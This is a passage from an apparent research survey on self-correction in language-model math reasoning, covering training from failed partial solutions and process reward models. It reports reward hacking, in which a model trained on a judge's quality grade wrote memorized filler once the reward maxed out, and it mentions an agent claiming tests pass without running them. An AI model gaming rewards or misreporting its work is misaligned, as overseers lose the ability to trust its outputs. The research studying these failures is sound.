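| 100 | 26.6 | 5.3 | 44.1 | 3.6 |

The proportion of corrections made no consistent difference to accuracy or repair. One possible reason is that the errors came from Qwen3 8B and may have differed from those the trained models make. The solutions without a wrong candidate could also contain many corrections of earlier steps, so even the 0% set may have taught some repair.

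Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The study compares two MiroMind-M1 models with their versions before reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the 7B model and 4.6 for the 32B model, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had fewer wrong first answers left to fix, so their net repair rates rose slightly more than those figures suggest, but most of the improvement came from better first answers. Kumar and colleagues had seen much the same when they rewarded only the second of two attempts.

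### Repairs made before the first answer

The main objection to *First Try Matters* is that it misses corrections made before the model's first candidate answer. If a model makes a sign error, notices it ten lines later and then reaches the right answer, the study records a correct first try. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first candidate and 3,676 after it, so many repairs could go uncounted. The 7.7 points that reinforcement learning added to first answers may therefore reflect many new repairs or none.

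In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues reported counts that cover the whole chain of thought. They used GPT-5 to find solutions in which a model made a mistake, corrected it and reached the right answer. They then separated corrections that followed a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those in which the model began to doubt an earlier step without a visible error.

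| Model | After a visible error | Without a visible error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 576 | 179 |
| Qwen3 14B | 484 | 138 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 475 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 471 | 209 |

The first three models, which had no reasoning training of this kind, corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of 4,800 solutions each. Assuming the four reasoning models also wrote 4,800 solutions each, they corrected themselves in 13% to 16%. With the same mix of problems, most of which came from MATH500, the figures in *First Try Matters* would give a gain of about 5 points after the first answer for both Qwen3 8B and the 7B DeepSeek model. The difference between that gain and the 13% to 16% suggests that reasoning models make many of their corrections before they give any answer, and that the objection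 is serious.

The size of that difference is uncertain. A solution that contains a correction might have reached the right answer anyway, for example through a later check. GPT-5 made the judgments, and Kou and colleagues found that a language model judge could report a trend in revisions opposite to the one human reviewers reported. The gap between fewer than 50 corrections and more than 600 is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but the exact counts are less reliable.

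The counts also don't show that rewarding final answers caused the increase. The two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, with no reinforcement learning of their own, but corrected themselves about as often as the Qwen3 models. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could count corrections in the same model just before and after reinforcement learning, including those made before the first candidate answer.

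When models began to doubt their reasoning without a visible error, the doubt was usually misplaced. Kim and colleagues found that the reasoning had gone wrong in an average of 24.4% of such cases across four reasoning models, with 37.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model and 15.8% for Qwen3 14B. They argue that such doubt is still worthwhile, because a model that waits for a contradiction will never notice an error that doesn't produce one. That is reasonable as long as needless checks seldom lead the model to abandon a right answer, but these figures don't measure how often that happens.

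They also tested whether expressing doubt helps. They cut off failed solutions by Qwen3 base models, added a short remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. When they cut near the end and added nothing, almost none did. But they started only with failed solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the remark makes a correct solution wrong.

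### Looking for the cause of an error

Chen and colleagues sorted the steps of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by type and found that the model often reviewed its work but rarely identified the cause of a problem and changed its approach. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each solution off after that answer, and prompted the model with instructions and examples to look for causes and alternatives. The models then corrected 43 of the 62.

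This suggests that the models could repair many errors that their usual checks had missed. The researchers used the correct answers to select the failures, so the result doesn't measure intrinsic self-correction. They also didn't report how many of the 62 the models would have solved by continuing from the same point without the prompt.

Asking for an explanation worked less well on an open-ended task. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight leading models of the time write new trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts (23.0%) met the rules. After being told which questions had failed, the models explained the failures and tried again, which raised the average pass rate to 44.1%. But of 120 failures sorted by type, 97 were followed by the same type of failure. The researchers attribute most of the gain to chance,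 since another try can produce a valid question even if the model hasn't understood what was wrong.

Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more from reflection than other models did, so habits learned on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to this kind of task. But the experiment had only 64 sessions, and the language models that graded the questions agreed only moderately with human graders.

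Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on a newer model, MiniMax-M2, and found some progress in mathematics. It solved 93.9% of the problems, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote about three times as many steps per solution. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, it did proportionally more self-checking in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. It still rarely looked for the cause of an error, and the comparison doesn't establish whether the checks made its solutions correct or were more common in solutions that were already going well.

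## Reinforcement learning that starts from a wrong partial solution

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by making fewer mistakes, without learning to repair them. Several methods from late 2025 and 2026 prevent this by starting the model from a partial solution that has already gone wrong and rewarding it only if it still reaches the right answer.

### Why the model has to repair

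Most versions follow the same steps:

1. A program picks a solution with a wrong answer and cuts it off partway. The part it keeps is the prefix.
2. The model receives the problem and the prefix, as if it had just written the prefix itself.
3. The model writes several continuations, and the program checks their final answers.
4. Training makes the successful continuations more likely and the others less likely. It doesn't train the model to write the prefix.

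Unlike supervised error injection, this gives the model no written correction to copy, so it has to find its own way back.

Suppose a model goes wrong in a share *e* of its solutions and recovers from a share *r* of those mistakes. Then

*accuracy = (1 − e) + e × r*

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 20% of its attempts and recovers in 25% of those, so its accuracy is 85%. Ordinary training could raise accuracy to 92.5% by halving the mistake rate, without improving recovery. If every attempt starts after a mistake, accuracy equals the recovery rate, so the model can increase its reward only by recovering more often.

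Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives models little practice at recovering from mistakes. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched models' solutions for phrases that predict failure. Late in training, 591 of OLMo2 1B's GSM8K solutions contained "Let's recheck", and only 5.6% of those were right. The model reached such points about as often throughout training, and its success from them rose only in step with its overall accuracy. Wang and Chen attribute this to so few solutions recovering from these points that training has almost no successes to reinforce. Late recoveries are rare in stronger models too. Of the MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved in *PS-PPO* (2026), only 7.1% still had less than an 80% chance of success when the solution was three-quarters written.

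The model practices different skills depending on where the partial solution is cut off. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that works in a computer terminal, starting it just before steps where it had made recurring mistakes, such as claiming that tests pass without running them. The agent therefore practiced avoiding mistakes and never had to undo one. After training, it repeated the measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often in new situations.

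Cutting a failed solution early can have the same effect, because the error may come after the cut. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3 4B continued its own failed solutions to competition problems from ten points. It often succeeded from early points, but past a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

### The learning signal in a nearly solved problem

In GRPO, a group of answers that are all right teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers as

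*1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ*

where *p* is the chance of success and *N* the number of attempts. Take a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, and suppose it makes 16 attempts. Then suppose that, from partway through one of its rare failed solutions, it succeeds half of the time.

| | From the question | From the failed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 50% |
| Expected wrong answers in 16 attempts | 0.16 | 8 |
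| Groups with both right and wrong answers | 14.9% | over 99.99% |
| Weight of the problem in training | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The weight in the last row is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), the standard deviation of the reward. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) derives it for GRPO. In variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the weight is *p*(1 − *p*), so the failed prefix counts about 25 times as much as the question instead of five times.

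The prefix also changes what the model learns from a wrong answer. Without it, in a group with 15 right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87, so training makes its whole text less likely, including the first mistake. This mainly teaches the model to avoid mistakes. Attempts from a failed prefix all share the same beginning, so training compares only what the model wrote after it.

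### Failure-prefix conditioning

Kim and colleagues applied this to saturated problems, which a model solves almost every time. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. It solved 2,147 of them 121 to 127 times each. For each of these, they took one failed attempt, cut it at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length, and measured how often the model solved the problem when it continued from each cut. They kept the prefix with the success rate closest to 50%. The errors in these prefixes were therefore the model's own, at least when training began.

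They then trained the model with 16 attempts per problem and tested it on five sets of competition problems, with no prefix.

| Training problems | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| All of MATH | 40.9 |
| Saturated problems, from the question | 40.7 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| Saturated problems, from failed prefixes | 44.5 |
| The same, with every failed attempt cut at half its length | 44.3 |
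| Failed prefixes plus the harder MATH problems | 42.3 |

After ordinary training had stalled, training on failed prefixes added 3.9 points without any new problems. Adding the same number of new problems helped about as much, and the model trained on them reached 44.4% when it could write longer answers. Selecting prefixes carefully made little difference, with targets of 25% and 75% success giving scores of 44.2% and 43.9%. Adding harder problems lowered the score, though the reason is less clear. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems soon became saturated.

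Those scores measure complete solutions, so they could have risen without the models getting better at repairing mistakes. To test repair directly, the researchers chose 131 MATH500 questions that each of five models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They cut off one of the model's own wrong solutions at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and the model continued 32 times from each point. They then did the same with a right solution. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models continued from the first 30% of a solution.

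| Training | No prefix | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Saturated problems, from the question | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failed prefixes, 50% target | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed prefixes, cut at half | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Models trained on new problems and models trained on failed prefixes were almost equally accurate when solving problems from scratch. After a bad start, however, training on new problems led to a 16.9-point loss in accuracy, compared with 6.5 and 3.3 points for training on failed prefixes. The difference persisted at other lengths, and better problem-solving alone can't explain it.

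Models trained on failed prefixes also gained less from a good start, which Kim and colleagues describe as a mild tendency to depart from correct work. Arithmetic ties the two effects together, however, because each model continued its own solutions. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*,

*p = p × R + (1 − p) × W*

where *R* is its average success rate from partway through its right solutions and *W* the same for its wrong ones. (This is only approximate here, because the cuts depended on the length of the finished solution.) If *p* is 50% and *W* rises from 30% to 40%, *R* has to fall from 70% to 60%. The lower gain from good starts may therefore be another view of the same change, in which the first 30% of a solution matters less to the outcome.

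The model may have become better at recovering from early mistakes, or it may now make its mistakes later. Giving all five models the same prefixes, each with a known error, would distinguish between these explanations. It would also help to test the models on correct work by someone else, where the formula doesn't apply and distrusting the work would be harmful.

### Training against an opponent

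Researchers can have a model produce errors deliberately instead of collecting its failures. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes *guided adversarial self-play* (GASP), in which the same model plays two roles. The method starts with problems the model can reliably solve. A program cuts one of the model's correct solutions at the beginning, or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. As the polluter, the model rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it reads naturally but contains a false statement. In its ordinary role, the model continues from there. The ordinary role earns a reward for the right answer, and the polluter earns one when the ordinary role fails.

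Li and colleagues found recoveries too rare at first, so they added guidance. They showed the model both the clean and the corrupted passage and had it write a short repair. Training then made that repair more likely when the model saw only the corrupted passage.

The table gives GSM8K results in percent. The recovery test used problems the model had solved four times out of four, and GPT-5 wrote the corruptions. For the last column, the model saw its own wrong answer and was told that the answer was wrong.

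| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Recovery from planted errors | Fix rate on its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 58.7 → 70.3 | 12.4 → 95.6 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 67.9 → 72.4 | 14.3 → 98.6 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 → 82.9 | 13.8 → 98.2 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.9 → 93.7 | 14.7 → 98.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

The models learned to recover from nearly every planted error but fixed at most about a tenth of their own. Part of that gap comes from difficulty, since a model's own errors fall on problems it finds hard. Distribution mismatch would also produce such a gap, because the polluter is the same model deliberately making errors where it would otherwise have been right. For Qwen3 8B, the share of all problems where a wrong first answer was corrected hardly changed, from about 0.6% before training to 0.7% after, because better first answers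 left fewer errors to fix.

The recovery figures also overstate how well the models recover from errors. On the full benchmark, the two smallest models reached 78.5% and 79.7% after a planted error, which is higher than their clean accuracy. An error shouldn't make a problem easier, so the correct work before it must have helped. The clean gains may be inflated too. Qwen3 8B's starting score of 84.9% is low for grade-school problems, given that its first answers in *First Try Matters* were 92.2% correct on the harder MATH500. Training limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and if the tests did the same, some of the gains may come from the models learning to finish within the limit.

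Qwen3 8B recovered 44.4% of the time without guidance and 66.9% of the time when guided by repairs that GPT-5 wrote. Li and colleagues argue that the model's own repairs work better than GPT-5's because the model already assigns them a fairly high probability. Their explanation of why guidance was necessary is less convincing. They write that most groups of attempts contained no recovery, but at an average recovery rate of 12%, more than 99% of groups of 64 would contain at least one if all corruptions were equally hard. Some corruptions must therefore have been much harder than the average suggests.

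Qwen3 8B learned all this through LoRA on its attention and MLP layers. Low-rank training can therefore teach recovery from planted errors, even though it failed in Ye and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

### Calculation and reasoning errors

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of planted error. GPT-4o-mini wrote a flawed first step for each problem, with either a calculation error, such as a flipped sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. In one example, the step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. For the seven-sided polygon in the problem, the wrong formula gives an impossible 252 degrees, so a model that used it could have noticed the error.

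They trained Qwen3 4B on 500 problems and tested it on 100 others, with and without a flawed first step.

| Training | Clean problems (%) | Flawed first step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both | 41 | 24 |

Ordinary training added 10 points on clean problems and nothing on problems that started with a flawed step, as one would expect if it teaches a model to avoid errors rather than repair them. After training on both kinds of error, the model kept the gain on clean problems and solved five more of the problems with a flawed step. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the five-problem gain could easily be chance, and the ranking of the two kinds of error is even less certain. None of the errors were the model's own, and it made only two attempts per problem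 in training. At a 20% success rate, only 32% of such pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one, so most pairs taught it nothing.

### Stale prefixes

A model's own failures stop being on-policy data once training changes the model. Kim and colleagues saw progress level off after 600 steps, and another 600 steps with the same prefixes brought no improvement. When they collected new failures from the step-600 model and trained on them, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. This gain is small for a procedure that requires so much sampling. The first round used 3.3 billion tokens to find the saturated problems and 1.9 billion to choose the cuts, although more efficient versions would need about 0.6 and 0.1 billion.

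Zhu and colleagues avoid a separate collection stage by reusing failures from the training run. If a model solves a problem six or seven times out of eight, it later restarts from part of a failed attempt. If it solves the problem only once or twice, it restarts from part of a successful one. The program adjusts the length of these partial attempts, called prefixes, to keep success near 50%. When prefixes were fixed at half length, success on problems solved seven times out of eight gradually rose to 65%. The method also works for coding agents, replaying their saved actions to restore the state of the files. It raised Qwen3 14B's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 27.4% to 29.5%. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and training speed, but not whether the model repaired its mistakes.

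Another way to address staleness is to use errors from a weaker model. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 4B Base on prefixes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained 4B model averaged 42.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 40.7% when it trained on prefixes it had written itself before training. Its own errors were harder to recover from at first, but they became easier more quickly. Between steps 1,000 and 1,200, they lowered its success rate by 2.2 points, while the weaker model's errors lowered it by 3.9. Training on the weaker model's errors also made answers 89% longer and each training step 37% slower.

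It is unclear how much of this gain came from repairing mistakes. Prefixes of random tokens, which contain no mistakes, brought the model to 40.5%, almost the same as prefixes containing its own errors. In one published example, the weaker model had to add up all the possible enrollments of a school with 150 to 200 students. It wrote that 103 lies between 150 and 200, then counted only two of the nine possible numbers. The trained model wrote "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", started over and got the right sum. It never mentioned either mistake, and the reward didn't require it to. *Re²* (2026) makes restarting an explicit option by training a model to choose between continuing a partial solution and starting again.

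## Rewards for single steps

A model that starts from a wrong partial solution has to recover to reach the right answer, but a reward for the final answer gives the step that retracts the mistake no more credit than the routine calculations around it. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores every step of a solution, so training with one could in principle reward the retraction itself. Whether it does depends mostly on how developers label the steps that the PRM learns from.

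### How a PRM learns to score steps

A PRM is usually a language model modified to output a number between 0 and 1 after each step. It learns from solutions with labeled steps. Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and researchers still use the resulting dataset, PRM800K.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) produces them automatically. A model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks which continuations reach the known right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn *K* continuations into a label:

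*soft label = number of right continuations / K*

*hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is right, otherwise 0*

They used hard labels with eight continuations per step. In a hypothetical example, a baker fills 5 trays with 18 rolls each, sells two-thirds of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 10. How many bags does the baker fill? From the question alone, 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, 3.

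| Step | Right continuations | Soft label | Hard label | Change in chance of success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 18 = 90 rolls. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | +12.5 |
| The baker sells two-thirds, so 60 are left. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | −62.5 |
| 60 ÷ 10 = 6 bags. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −12.5 |
| Wait, 60 is the number sold. 90 − 60 = 30 are left. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | +87.5 |
| 30 ÷ 10 = 3 bags. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

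The second step is wrong and the fourth retracts it. The soft labels show both events clearly, but the hard labels show neither, because at least one continuation from each point recovered. Soft labels are imprecise, though. When the true chance is 50%, eight continuations give a standard error of about 18 points, so a change of 12.5 points could easily be noise.

The PRM learns to predict these labels from the problem and the steps so far. It can then score new solutions without any continuations or a known answer.

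### Choosing, revising and training

The simplest way to use a PRM is to have a model write several solutions, score them with the PRM, and keep the one with the highest score. A PRM can also guide a search by scoring partial solutions so that weak ones are discarded early. Neither use changes the model that writes the solutions, so it doesn't learn to recover from its mistakes.

Developers can also use a PRM to find where a model should revise. A program cuts the solution just before the first low-scoring step and has the model write a different one. Tyen and colleagues did this with errors whose location they already knew. This can repair a solution, but it doesn't improve the model unless someone trains the model on the result. It also isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the PRM finds the error.

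Reinforcement learning on step scores changes the model. In *Math-Shepherd*, it raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Choosing among the trained model's solutions then raised accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH. Of the three uses of step scores, only reinforcement learning can train recovery by itself, and it does so only if retracting a mistake is rewarded more than continuing with it.

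### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step helped:

*progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it*

The last column of the baker example shows this quantity. The retraction gains 87.5 points, more than any other step, and the mistake loses 62.5. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the difference between the final chance and the initial one, so making a mistake and retracting it earns no more in total than going straight to the same point. The mistake keeps its own penalty because the progress term credits each step only with the change it caused. SCoRe's progress bonus relies on a similar separation between attempts.

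Scoring a step only by the chance of success after it mixes the value of the step with the value of what came before. In an example by Setlur and colleagues, a search can keep a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points and drop one that raises it by 20, because the first started from a better position. This matters for recovery because a retraction always starts from a bad position. A retraction that raises the chance from 10% to 50% still ranks below a routine step that leaves it at 80%.

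The chance of success depends on which model writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and recommend that it differ from the model being trained. If the two are the same, adding the progress reward gives the same policy update as rewarding final answers alone. A very weak prover fails no matter which step it continues from, so no step registers as progress. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step, even after a mistake, so the mistake and its retraction both score close to zero.

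One way to get a prover of suitable strength is to give the current model *K* tries and count a success if any is right. Its chance of success is then

*1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*

where *p* is the chance with one try. Suppose a mistake lowers *p* from 20% to 10%. With one try, the drop is 10 points. With four tries, the chance falls from 59% to 34%, which makes the mistake easier to see. With 32 tries, it falls only from 99.9% to 96.6%. Setlur and colleagues found accordingly that provers with more than one try worked better, as long as *K* wasn't too large.

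Tests of the method used Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and process reward models (PRMs) trained to predict progress. Search guided by progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by a model that scores only finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% and required about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on final-answer scoring by only 1% to 2%. The gains in accuracy could come from fewer mistakes as well as from more repairs, since progress rewards encourage both.

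### Repairs that hide the error

Automatic labels have a problem that gets worse as models get better at recovering. If the model that writes the continuations repairs a mistake, the continuation reaches the right answer and counts as evidence that the wrong step was right. With hard labels, a single repair is enough. Suppose the model recovers from a mistake in a share *r* of its continuations. The chance that eight continuations label the wrong step as right is

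*1 − (1 − r)⁸*

Suppose a step is labeled correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistaken step has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. At a recovery rate of 25%, the chance is 90%. A process reward model (PRM) trained on such labels gives the mistake a high score, so retracting it later can raise the score very little.

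Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on PRM800K and found that the hard labels were right for 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. More capable models didn't reliably lead to more accurate labels. The errors also included correct steps that were labeled wrong because all the continuations failed later.

They address the first kind of error by having a language model read each successful continuation and decide whether it explicitly corrected the step. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the baker example, both successes after the second step must have corrected it, so its count drops from 2 of 8 to 0 of 8 and its hard label becomes 0. The retraction keeps its label of 1 because the continuations after it do not need to correct it.

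Relabeling raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% when Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote the continuations and a model of the same size judged them. Nearly a third of the steps are still mislabeled. A second procedure trains the PRM on these labels, replaces any label that differs too much from the PRM's score, and trains it again. This can also correct the labels of right steps that the continuations had marked as wrong.

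One example problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution finds the factors 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after relabeling and to 35.8 after the second procedure.

Xie and colleagues tested how well the PRMs chose among eight solutions, but did not test them in reinforcement learning. For solutions by Qwen2.5 14B, the PRM with the original labels averaged 71.5% over four benchmarks, below the 72.7% that Qwen reached with a single answer. Relabeling raised the PRM's average to 74.7%, and the second procedure raised it to 75.9%. Taking the most common answer, without a PRM, gave 75.8%.

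### Retractions that earn nothing

Human labels avoid that problem but have another. The PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, so the dataset has no labels for the steps after it. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) define those later steps as wrong. They label the whole solution so far rather than the single step, so once a solution contains an error, every later label is also "wrong". In the baker example, this applies to everything from the second step on, including the retraction and the right answer.

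The convention is reasonable because, after a mistake, it is often unclear what it means for the next step to be right. For example, a solution may divide 60 by 10 correctly when one of those numbers is already wrong. The definition works for solutions that never revise earlier steps, and Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to those. But a PRM that followed it perfectly would not reward a model for retracting a mistake, because the score would be as low after a successful retraction as before it.

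Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a similar assumption into the reward. Their PRM estimates *h*, the chance that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the solution is still on track is the product of (1 − *h*) over all steps so far, and each step earns

*log(1 − h)*

Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, this reward is never above zero. If *h* is 0.9 for the second step of the baker example, the chance of being on track falls to a tenth of its earlier value and can't rise again. A retraction therefore gets a reward of at most zero, which is what any harmless step gets.

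Jia and colleagues sketch a fix for their definition. A program would represent the solution as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to whatever follows from it. When the model retracts a statement, the program would delete it and rewrite the rest as an ordinary solution without backtracking. The PRM would score this version, so a step that removed an error would lower the estimated chance of an error. They haven't tested the idea, and it requires a reliable way to decide which statements each retraction cancels.

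Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, have tested a more direct solution. After each step, their PRM gives two probabilities. One is the chance that the step breaks a valid solution, and the other is the chance that it repairs an invalid one. The score then follows from the previous score:

*valid now = valid before × (1 − break) + invalid before × repair*

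Suppose the solution has a 10% chance of being valid, and the next step has a break probability of 5% and a repair probability of 80%. After that step, the chance rises to 81.5%. If the repair probability were fixed at zero, as the first-error convention implies, the chance would fall to 9.5%.

The human labels contain very few repairs, so the PRM also trains on solutions labeled only by their final result. These labels can teach it that a solution recovered at some point. To check what the PRM had learned, Gan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3 32B, label about 10,000 pairs of steps. The PRM generally gave higher repair scores to steps that Qwen3 32B labeled as repairs than to steps it labeled as leaving an error in place.

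They also trained a version with the repair probability fixed at zero. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the PRM guided a search, by 0.8 when it chose among finished solutions, and by 2.2 after reinforcement learning. Recognizing repairs therefore seems to make the scores more useful. But these accuracies don't show whether the model trained on the scores repaired more of its mistakes.

### Finding the first error

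The standard test for PRMs is ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that there was none. A PRM has to find exactly that step, or recognize that the solution is free of errors. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy on wrong solutions, *a*, with its accuracy on right ones, *b*:

*F1 = 2ab / (a + b)*

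A PRM that approves everything has a *b* of 100% but an *a* of zero, so it scores zero.

Some PRMs from 2026 were trained with much less labeling. Jia and colleagues used only one correctness label per solution. Their PRM combines its error estimates for all the steps into one estimate for the solution, giving more weight to the highest ones. Using only the highest estimate had failed because the PRM learned to give near-zero estimates until the last step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used no correctness labels. They had a general model judge many solutions together and estimate how plausible each possible position of the first error was, then trained the PRM to agree with those estimates.

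| PRM | Labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | Eight continuations per step | 48.7 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| The same, repairs relabeled | Eight continuations per step | 67.6 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| The same, with the second procedure | Eight continuations per step | 77.9 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | Final answer right or wrong | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
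| Jia and colleagues, 4B | Any error found by people | 78.1 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | None | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | Human step labels and final results | – | – | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B (2025) | Filtered automatic labels | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

Except for the first three, the rows differ in base model and amount of data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Among the first three, relabeling repaired continuations alone added 14 points.

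Scores drop sharply on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The 7B PRM by Jia and colleagues found the first error in 51.2% of the wrong GSM8K solutions but only 11.3% of the wrong Omni-MATH ones. If a program used this PRM to choose where a model should revise, it would usually choose the wrong place on the problems where the model most needs help.

A high ProcessBench score matters less for choosing among solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had several PRMs choose among eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Average accuracy was 60.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 60.4% with *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, which scores only 31.5 on ProcessBench. A perfect choice would have given 69.1%. ProcessBench is also a weak test of how PRMs judge retractions, because they only have to find the first error, and what the solution does afterward doesn't count.

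### More checking on solved problems

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *PAPO* that rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer made a model check its work more often. Their reward is coarser than a PRM's step scores. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores the quality of the reasoning in a whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1, using a reference solution.

The method sums two advantages. The first is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, and the second compares quality grades among the right answers and is zero for wrong ones. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right, and the judge grades six of them 1 and two 0.5. The ordinary GRPO advantage is then zero for all eight. The quality advantage is about +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two, so training continues to favor better reasoning.

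On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 46.3% when trained with rewards for final answers only, and at 51.3% when trained with rewards for single steps as well. Tan and colleagues found that, on problems both models solved, the model trained with both rewards wrote explicit checks in 47.7% of its solutions, while the other model did so in 22.7%.

These figures aren't evidence that the model repairs its mistakes. All the solutions in the comparison ended with a right answer, and the other model solved the same problems with fewer than half as many checks. Some checks may have caught an earlier mistake, but the figures include every check, whether or not there was anything to fix. Length is another possible cause, because answers grew to about 4,600 tokens with both rewards.

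The reward may also have encouraged checking directly, if the judge gave better grades to solutions that showed it. Three people graded 500 solutions with the same rubric, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 94.6% of those with right answers. Their verdicts and the judge's did not differ greatly on solutions that contained phrases associated with checking. This makes it less likely that the judge favored such phrases more than people do, though people may favor them too.

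The rubric could even discourage visible repairs. It gives full marks to fully correct reasoning and half marks to reasoning with minor issues. If the judge counts a retracted mistake as a minor issue, training favors an error-free solution over a repaired one.

### How models exploit step rewards

A PRM's score is only an estimate of good reasoning, and reinforcement learning finds text that scores well for other reasons. Tan and colleagues saw this when they used the quality grade as the only reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. The answers then grew much longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum. The model ended up writing memorized filler unrelated to the question. This collapse happened even though the judge had a reference solution for every problem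 and had agreed with people on 91.2% of ordinary answers.

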